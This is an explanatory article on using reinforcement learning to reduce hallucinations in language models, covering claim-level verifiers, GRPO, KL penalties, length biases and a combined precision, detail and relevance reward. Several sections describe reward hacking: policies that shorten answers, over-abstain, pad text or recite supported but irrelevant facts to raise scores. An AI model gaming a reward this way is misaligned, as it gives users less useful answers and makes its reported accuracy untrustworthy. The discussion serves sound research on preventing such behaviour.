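# Reinforcement learning for factual accuracy in language models: reward design, KL penalties and the role of reasoning

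## How reinforcement learning is used to make a language model more accurate

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This process has no step that checks the text against facts, and chatbots built on such models sometimes invent birth dates, film credits or scientific references. Researchers call these hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

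Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce hallucinations in a language model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. A verifier, which is a program or a second model, checks each answer against evidence and gives it a numerical score, called the reward. Training then updates the policy to make answers with high rewards more likely. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reward, because a model can score well on accuracy by saying almost nothing.

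*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the prompt or a document the user supplied, from extrinsic hallucination, which cannot be verified against the model's training data. Work on factual accuracy mostly concerns extrinsic hallucination. In this work, the user asks a question without supplying documents, and the model answers from what it learned in training.

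### Short answers and long answers

The question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" has one right answer, Punta Gorda, which a dataset can store as a key. A judge compares the model's reply with the key and labels it correct, incorrect or an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer. The hallucination rate on such short-form questions is the share of incorrect replies. Developers must also choose how to score abstentions. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that if an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it.

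Many different biographies would be acceptable answers to the prompt "Tell me a bio of Yo-Yo Ma", and each would contain dozens of statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such long-form answers with mathematics and programming, where software can check a solution symbolically or run the code. No tool can check a page of prose this way, and a language model that grades the whole page may itself hallucinate. A single grade would also be too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

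### Checking a long answer claim by claim

The usual way round this is to turn one long answer into many short ones. A language model extracts the claims, each a single checkable statement. A search of Wikipedia or the web retrieves evidence for each claim, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. The share of claims with support is the answer's factual precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

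*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a renowned flutist, born in 1951 in Paris. Of the three claims in that sentence, only the birthplace is correct, since Ma plays the cello and was born in 1955, so the precision is one third.

FActScore introduced this way of scoring, with Wikipedia as its evidence. Min and colleagues first had people score biographies, at a cost of about $4 each. Among the 2023 systems they tested, precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. Later claims in a biography were also wrong more often than earlier ones, so cutting an answer short tends to raise its precision. An automatic version of the procedure then estimated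 the human scores with an error below 2%.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites claims that contain vague references, such as "his film credits", and drops those not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as checkable. SAFE's extractor had produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims about events and states, and uses neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary measure.

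Precision doesn't measure how much an answer leaves out, as Min and colleagues acknowledged. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add an approximate measure of recall. Both set K, the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain; VeriScore uses the median number of claims across the answers of all models under test. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 30, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has precision 0.75, recall 0.5 and a score of 0.6. An answer with three claims, all supported, has precision 1, recall 0.1 and a score of 0.18.

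An unsupported claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55% and contradicted under 3%. For nearly all the rest, the evidence was inconclusive, often because the claim was too general or because no page mentioned part of it. VeriScore counts these inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a reward based on it discourages true statements that are hard to look up as well as false ones.

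Speed matters too, since training requires many checks. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check each answer. Chen and colleagues at Meta ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

### Three ways to train on the result

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with target answers, raising the probability of each token in the target. This teaches the model to imitate the targets, and Tian and colleagues give an example of how a model can be accurate but imitate poorly. A model that almost always writes "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born is right, but its loss is very high if the training text phrases the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, can have a much lower loss.

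Preference training replaces the target with a comparison. For a prompt x, someone or something has marked one answer, y_w, as better than another, y_l. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the most common method, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the policy, π_ref is the reference model (a frozen copy, usually of the starting model), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction is the probability the policy gives an answer divided by the probability the reference model gives it. The loss falls as the better answer's fraction grows relative to the worse answer's, and β controls how far the policy departs from the reference model. The pairs exist before training, so no verifier has to run during it. The drawback is that the policy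 keeps learning from answers sampled before training began.

Online reinforcement learning samples new answers from the current policy at every step and scores them immediately. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, tested the effect of this fresh sampling by comparing two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version drew the solutions from the starting model, and the online version drew them from the model as it changed during training. The two performed similarly early on, but the online version later performed clearly better. Online reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model.

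### One step of GRPO in numbers

The update needs to know whether a reward is good for the prompt in question. A precision of 0.6 may be excellent for an obscure chemist and poor for Napoleon. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. GRPO samples a group of answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout i is

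$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation over the group. Suppose the policy writes four biographies of the same person and the reward is factual precision. The mean reward in this invented example is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.224.

| Rollout | Claims | Supported | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
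|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, in proportion to their advantages. A clipping rule removes the benefit of changing any token's probability beyond a set limit in one step. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the eight true claims in D become less likely along with the twelve false ones.

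Rollout A is reinforced three times as strongly as B, although B makes sixteen true claims and A only three, because the reward is precision and A is the most precise answer. The effect adds up over many training steps. Chen and colleagues at Meta found that rewarding factuality alone led their model to write much shorter and less detailed answers, and they then built a reward that also counts detail and relevance. Raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

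Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages for prompts whose rollouts score nearly alike, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the best and worst rollouts differ by only 0.02, which could easily be verifier noise, yet their advantages are +1.41 and −1.41, larger in magnitude than those of A and D. The Meta group left the division out, and under their version the advantages in the table would be the differences from the mean. If all rollouts earn exactly the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the prompt gives the policy little or nothing to learn from. This becomes a practical concern when the reward has only two values.

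### Why teaching new facts can backfire

A seemingly easier approach is to fine-tune the model on accurate text so that it learns the facts it lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They counted a fact as unknown to Google's PaLM 2-S model if the model never gave the right answer across many differently worded prompts and repeated samples. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts.

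The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. The damage was clearest on test questions that the original model had always answered correctly. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got 55.8% of these right, against 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts.

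In 2023, the OpenAI researcher John Schulman proposed that fine-tuning a model on answers beyond its knowledge causes hallucinations by teaching it to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this explanation against another, that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with plausible names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. If Schulman's explanation were right, both sets should do equal harm. With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had plausible names, and by at most 4 when they had random identifiers.

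This is good evidence for interference, but only as a cause of one kind of error. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Made-up answers about things the model never learned may have a different cause. According to the review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in training. Both explanations could well be true.

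Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy for the loss of old facts that is directly relevant to reinforcement learning. They penalised the KL divergence between the model's outputs and those of a lightly trained snapshot. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalising changes in the model's weights was much less effective.

Meanwhile, other researchers had concluded that a model should train on its own answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported strong evidence for this in *FLAME*. When they gave Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, a retrieval system, its FActScore on biographies rose from 39.1 to 55.4. They then fine-tuned the original model, without retrieval, on these more accurate biographies. It scored 35.7, lower than the 37.9 it reached after fine-tuning on biographies it had written without retrieval. Preference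 training widened the gap. The score fell to 23.5 when the retrieval-based biographies were the preferred answers, but rose to 41.6 when the pairs came from the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore.

Training a model on its own answers does not always make it more accurate, however. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the supervised part of this recipe on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and found that it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, since a model's own answers contain hallucinations too. Filtering the training answers to remove every claim that the model could not consistently recall did help. In a controlled comparison, known claims made up none, half or all of the factual content in the training answers, and precision on WildHalu, a test about 500 real-world entities, was 79.0%, 78.7% and 84.7% respectively. Precision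 improved only when all the claims were known, but that model also refused to write 214 of 500 biographies, against 4 for the model trained on unknown claims, although the training data for both contained the same number of refusals.

Online reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which a verifier scores. It can make a true statement more likely only if the model already produces that statement some of the time. It can therefore improve accuracy mostly by getting the model to state more consistently the facts it recalls only some of the time, and to leave out claims it tends to get wrong.

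### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

Tian and colleagues were among the first to turn factuality scores into training data. They had the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. They scored the biographies with FActScore, and in every pair about the same person, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer for DPO. On people outside the training set, Llama-2's biographies went from an average of 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts to 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect. Human raters confirmed a large gain for Llama-1. A second version used no outside evidence and instead scored each claim by how consistently the model repeated it when asked again. This also reduced errors, but the number of correct facts in Llama-1's biographies fell too, from 13.8 to 10.6. GPT-4 judged most of the FActScore-trained answers less conversational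 than before.

FLAME compared three sets of preference pairs to test how such training affects a general assistant, Llama-2 70B. Training on pairs chosen for helpfulness alone made answers longer and raised the number of errors per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. Training on pairs chosen for factuality alone cut the errors to 23.9, but a judge preferred the resulting model to the helpfulness-trained one only 40.8% of the time. The full method used both kinds of pair, applied the factuality pairs only to prompts that call for facts, and started from a model fine-tuned partly on its own answers. Its FActScore on biographies was 5.6 points higher than the standard recipe's, and the judge preferred it in 51.2% of comparisons.

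Training for factuality can also make answers shorter. On factual prompts, the model that Lin and colleagues trained for factuality alone wrote answers about a quarter shorter than those of the model trained for helpfulness, although only its biographies were shorter than those of the model it started from. Chen and colleagues at Meta later explained that an answer with fewer false statements is usually shorter, so the preferred answer in each pair tends to be the shorter one, and DPO teaches the model to be brief as well as accurate. They therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Online training can't filter pairs this way, because the policy keeps producing new answers and the reward has to score them whatever their length.

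The experiments of 2025 and 2026 built on this work and addressed three questions. The first is what the reward should measure, since precision alone favours the biography with three claims. The second is how to limit the policy's drift during training, so that the model does not lose its other abilities or stop answering. The third is whether it matters if the model reasons before it answers, since some of the models best at mathematics and code appear to hallucinate more than similar chat models.

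## What KL penalties and length penalties do

Developers have two main tools for keeping a factuality reward from distorting the policy. A KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model, and length controls regulate how long the answers are.

### The objective and its optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x, the divergence of the policy π from the reference model is

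$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. It is large when the policy often writes answers that the reference model would almost never write. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

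The first term is the average reward, and β sets the price of drift: each nat costs β units of reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives by rearranging it. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own answers, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

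Moving the reward inside the logarithm changes the denominator to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). This is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that and gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

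Real training only approaches this optimum, because it takes a limited number of steps and samples a limited number of answers. Some methods aim at the optimum directly. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from the same solution, which is unique for any positive β, and trains the policy until the logarithm of π/π_ref matches a form of the advantage divided by β.

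Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is treated as the evidence, and π\* is the posterior, meaning the prior updated on that evidence. Without the KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective without the KL term does not reward variety.

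The Bayesian view of Korbak and colleagues also separates two ways training can go wrong. The target π\* may be undesirable, or training may fail to reach a good target. This distinction matters for factuality because some of the shortening and evasion that researchers observe is already present in the target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view is less helpful for choosing β.

### What the penalty preserves

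Suppose that, for some question, the reference model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, and says "I don't know" in the remaining 10%. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
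| Correct | 1 | 30% | 48% | 75% |
| Wrong | 0 | 60% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 10% | 16% | 25% |

At β = 1, the penalty is so heavy that the policy still gives the wrong answer more than a third of the time. At β = 0.1, wrong answers almost disappear. The correct answer is three times as common as the abstention in every column. The relative odds of any two answers under π\* are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), and this factor is 1 for the correct answer and the abstention because their rewards are equal.

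A small KL penalty is most useful for choosing between policies that earn the same reward. A policy that always says "I don't know" earns the full reward, as does one that always answers correctly, so without the penalty the objective favors neither. The penalty makes it favor the policy closer to the reference model.

This protection is fragile, however. Suppose a correct answer earns only 0.7, perhaps because the verifier can't find evidence for all of it, while an abstention still earns 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives 13% correct answers and 87% abstentions. At β = 1, it gives 41% correct answers, 41% wrong answers and 18% abstentions, so the heavier penalty keeps the model from mostly abstaining, but most of the errors remain.

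### Why answers shorten even at the optimum

Length creates a similar problem. Suppose each claim a model makes is right 90% of the time, independently of its other claims. An answer with 5 claims then has no errors 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and an answer with 20 claims only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Suppose also that the reference model writes the two lengths equally often, and that the reward is 1 for an answer with no errors and 0 for any other.

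As β falls towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with every answer that contains an error removed. The remaining short answers outnumber the long ones by 59 to 12, so the even mix becomes 83% short and 17% long. The average number of claims falls from 12.5 to about 7.6. Even at β = 1, about 62% of the answers are short.

This can happen even when the optimiser works correctly. A stricter version of the same KL penalty could prevent it only by letting errors back in. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that if the reward is either 0 or 1, keeping only the rewarded answers gives the distribution closest to the original that always earns the reward. The 83/17 mix is therefore the smallest departure from this reference model that eliminates errors.

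A reward equal to factual precision also favors short answers, even though both lengths have an average precision of 90%. The optimum depends on exp(reward/β), which gives extra weight to the highest scores, and short answers get a perfect score more often. In the same example, a precision reward raises the share of short answers to 59% at β = 0.1 and to 83% at β = 0.01. With a small enough β, it acts like the all-or-nothing reward.

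Real answers probably do worse than this example because later claims tend to be less accurate than earlier ones, as Min and colleagues found in biographies.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training code estimates the KL divergence from answers sampled from the policy. It runs each answer through both models, subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each token, and adds up the differences. The average of this total over many samples approaches the KL divergence.

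Individual estimates can be far off. Say the policy completes a sentence with "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time, while the reference model gives each 50%. The true divergence is 0.193 nats, but a sample of "Paris" gives an estimate of 0.470 and a sample of "Lyon" gives −0.916, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. Some code therefore uses half the square of the log-ratio, which can't be negative either. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) uses this version. In the example, it gives 0.110 for "Paris" and 0.420 for "Lyon", with an average of 0.172, so it is steadier but slightly biased.

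Both estimates cover only prompts in the training set, so a policy can show little drift on requests for biographies while changing more on prompts outside that set.

Implementations also differ in where they put the penalty. PPO code usually subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO code usually adds it to the loss, after the rewards have become advantages. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group but does not rescale the KL term, so when the standard deviation is 0.224, as in the earlier example of four biographies, a β of 0.1 has roughly the effect of 0.022 on the original reward scale. The same β may therefore produce quite different penalties in two experiments.

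### How much drift a given β allows

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can gain at most 1 in reward by moving away from the reference model. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most 1/β nats, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1, 100 at β = 0.01 and 1,000 at β = 0.001.

These limits allow a lot of change. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), sampling n answers and keeping the best one produces a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000. A β of 0.1 therefore allows as much divergence as keeping the best of 60,000 answers to every prompt.

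A policy can also abandon most of the reference model's answers and incur only a small KL penalty. If the reference model says "I don't know" 1% of the time, a policy that always says it has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046, so even a modest gain in the factuality score would outweigh it. In practice, a small β affects the choice between answers that the reward scores almost equally, but it can't prevent a large change in behaviour that the reward clearly favours.

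### Evidence on whether the penalty helps

In an early test of the penalty with OpenAI's GPT-3 models, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved further from its starting point, the score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

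Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. The large model's score depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping training early would have. At any given distance, the penalty raised the small model's score without measurably improving the large model's.

This is a useful warning against treating the penalty as a cure for reward hacking, but it comes from one setup with very old models. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is more favourable to the penalty, saying that a higher one reduces over-optimisation at a given distance but may require more training steps.

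Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. The same book lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among those that did so as their training runs grew longer and their rewards became harder to exploit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set β to zero in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that a reward model learns from answers that resemble the reference model's, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves away from such answers, while a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem stays reliable. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

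The argument applies only partly to factuality. A verifier that checks claims against evidence is less arbitrary than a learned preference score, but it can still misjudge unusual wording or reward trivial claims. A policy that moves far enough from ordinary prose may well exploit these weaknesses.

Another objection is that the penalty can prevent useful learning. Vassoyan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. To succeed, the model had to depart from its earlier habits at a few critical tokens. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right token often rose and then fell back to its starting value. The researchers instead weighted the penalty at each token by the original model's certainty, so the policy could change more freely where the original model was unsure. The model learned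 the task considerably better with this weighted penalty.

A similar approach might help with facts, since models are often unsure when they reach a birth year or a place name. It would not help with errors that the original model makes with confidence, and one experiment with addition is limited evidence.

### Whether reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

Dropping the KL penalty would be riskier if online training tended to pull the model away from its original behavior. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL term. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their other scores hardly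 changed. The models trained by supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing older abilities.

Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of how much the weights had changed predicted forgetting far less well.

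Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. A method that fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, sampled afresh during training, stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written in advance drifted away as supervised fine-tuning did. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and under idealised conditions, online training converges on the policy closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. In the example with three kinds of answer, that policy gives 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions, and online training would then reach it without an explicit penalty.

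*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports part of this account. Its GRPO models also drifted less and forgot less than its fine-tuned ones. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL divergence seems to be a useful but imperfect warning sign of lost abilities.

For factuality, the more important limitation is that keeping a model close to its starting point does not keep its answers informative. In the length example, even the error-free policy closest to the starting model gives short answers 83% of the time. There is fairly good evidence that online reinforcement learning preserves old skills, but we can infer little from it about whether the model will keep using them to write full answers.

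### Controlling length directly

The simplest way to control length is to add a term to the reward that depends on it. Reasoning models often need one because their chains of thought grow too long. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, INTELLECT-2 used a small length penalty throughout training, while Kimi 1.5 gradually extended its target length. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, deducts reward from answers that approach the maximum length. A factuality reward tends to make answers too short instead, so its length term has to discourage short answers.

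The right size for a length term depends on β. In the example with 5-claim and 20-claim answers, a bonus of about 1.58β for the longer answers restores the even mix. That bonus is 0.158 at β = 0.1 and 0.0158 at β = 0.01. Keeping the larger bonus while lowering β to 0.01 would make almost every answer at the optimum long. With a light KL penalty, a fixed bonus or deduction for length can therefore easily move the policy from nearly all short answers to nearly all long ones, or the reverse. A target range is safer because once answers are inside it, changing their length further adds no reward.

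Preference training can also control for length, as Chen and colleagues at Meta did by using length-matched pairs for DPO. But matching lengths does not encourage detail, since two equally long answers can differ greatly in how much information they contain.

Training can also affect answer length unintentionally. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so every token in a short answer receives a larger update than a token in a long answer with the same advantage. This favours short answers when the advantage is positive, but when it is negative, each token in a long answer is penalised less, so the policy learns to make its bad answers longer.

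The four biographies from the earlier GRPO example show the size of the effect. Rollout A had 3 claims, rollout B had 20, and A's advantage was three times B's. If length is proportional to the number of claims, dividing by length makes the update to each of A's tokens 20 times as large as the update to each of B's. Rollout D's negative advantage was three times C's, but D was also twice as long, so the penalty on each of its tokens is only 1.5 times as large.

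Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, standard GRPO kept producing longer answers even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO formula itself does not contain it.

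Other experiments show a bias in the same direction. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method with the same property produced longer answers when it learned from both correct and incorrect attempts than from correct ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only good answers with training on only bad ones, then repeated the comparison with the corrected version of GRPO. The pattern in performance stayed the same, so the length bias does not seem to fully explain the difference between training on good and bad answers.

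*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep growing but accuracy does not improve. In factuality training, answers more often shrink, and Dr. GRPO only partly corrects this. It removes the extra weight that rollout A gets from being short, but A still has the highest precision and so the largest advantage.

There is also no single neutral way to average the loss. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a batch, so each token counts equally but long answers have more total influence. The balance between long and short answers can even reverse when training code adds up updates from several small batches. Do and colleagues report another hidden bias toward short answers. When their method reuses answers from an older version of the policy, it weights each answer by a product of one ratio per token. Most of these ratios are below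 1, so long answers count for less.

### Why neither length nor KL measures detail

A 300-word biography may contain twenty supported claims, or five claims padded with caveats and general praise. A minimum length rewards both equally, and padding is the safer way to reach it because a sentence with no checkable claim can't lower factual precision. A maximum length may remove useful facts along with the padding.

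KL divergence is even less closely related to what the user cares about. Gao and colleagues observed that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter the policy's behaviour substantially with little divergence. Suppose a policy adopts a friendlier tone, which adds 0.05 nats of divergence per token. Over 400 tokens this adds up to 20 nats, although the facts may all stay the same. Now suppose the reference model stops after five claims in 10% of its answers. A policy that always writes these short answers diverges by only 2.3 nats, although it omits most of the information that the reference model provided.

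A developer who wants to keep the detail therefore has to measure it separately, by counting the supported claims in each answer and rewarding the policy for them.

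## Scoring precision, detail and relevance together

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta built a reward based on both precision and the number of supported claims. It also includes a check that the answer addresses the question, because a model could otherwise score well with supported claims about an unrelated subject.

The policy writes a chain of thought and then an answer, each inside its own pair of markers. For an output y to a question x, the reward is

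$$R(y|x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } y \text{ is malformed} \\[4pt] \dfrac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(y_{\text{ans}} \succ y_{\text{ref}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answer, and F is the number of those claims that search results support. The last term is μ if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the starting model, and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count relative to precision.

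An output is malformed if the markers are missing or misplaced. A well-formed output can't score below 0, so a malformed one always scores lowest in its group. VeriScore evaluates only the answer, so a wrong guess in the chain of thought doesn't lower the reward if the model leaves it out of the answer.

### What each term guards against

The precision term, F/(T+1), penalises unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also reduces the advantage of very short answers. A single supported claim scores 0.5, three out of three score 0.75, and thirty out of thirty score 0.97, so the correction is negligible for answers with dozens of claims. In the earlier example of four biographies, rollout A (3 of 3 claims supported) beat rollout B (16 of 20) on plain precision, 1.00 to 0.80. With the extra 1, A scores 0.75 and B scores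 0.76.

The detail term, λ log(1+F), is the main defence against short answers. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less: the first ten supported claims add 2.4λ to the reward and the next ten only 0.65λ. To see what λ does, compare a short answer with 10 of 12 claims supported and a long one with 40 of 60:

| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 supported | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
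| 40 of 60 supported | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.03 |

The long answer scores higher than the short one once λ exceeds about 0.086. It has thirty more supported claims, but it also has twenty unsupported claims, compared with two in the short answer, and many readers would prefer the short answer.

λ also determines how doubtful a claim can be and still be worth including. Take an answer with 28 of 40 claims supported, and add one more. With no detail term, the expected reward rises only if the new claim has at least a 68% chance of being supported. At λ = 0.01 the threshold is 67%, and at λ = 0.1 it is 60%.

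Neither precision nor detail measures whether a response answers the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both measures but told the user almost nothing about Wildes. At the extreme, a model could score well by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

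The relevance term is meant to prevent this. The judge is the starting model, which first writes its own answer and then decides whether the policy's answer is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to verify facts, since VeriScore does that. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds about as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. Like a KL penalty, this term ties the policy to the starting model, but it compares answer quality and leaves the policy free to change the wording.

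### Checking an answer in under five seconds

The original VeriScore runs mostly in sequence, extracting claims one sentence at a time. At two minutes per answer, checking the roughly 16,000 rollouts in this experiment one after another would take about 22 days.

Chen and colleagues built a parallel version that extracts claims from all the sentences of an answer in one batch, runs the Google searches in parallel, and then verifies all the claims in another batch. A larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, does both the extraction and the verification. This brought the average time below five seconds.

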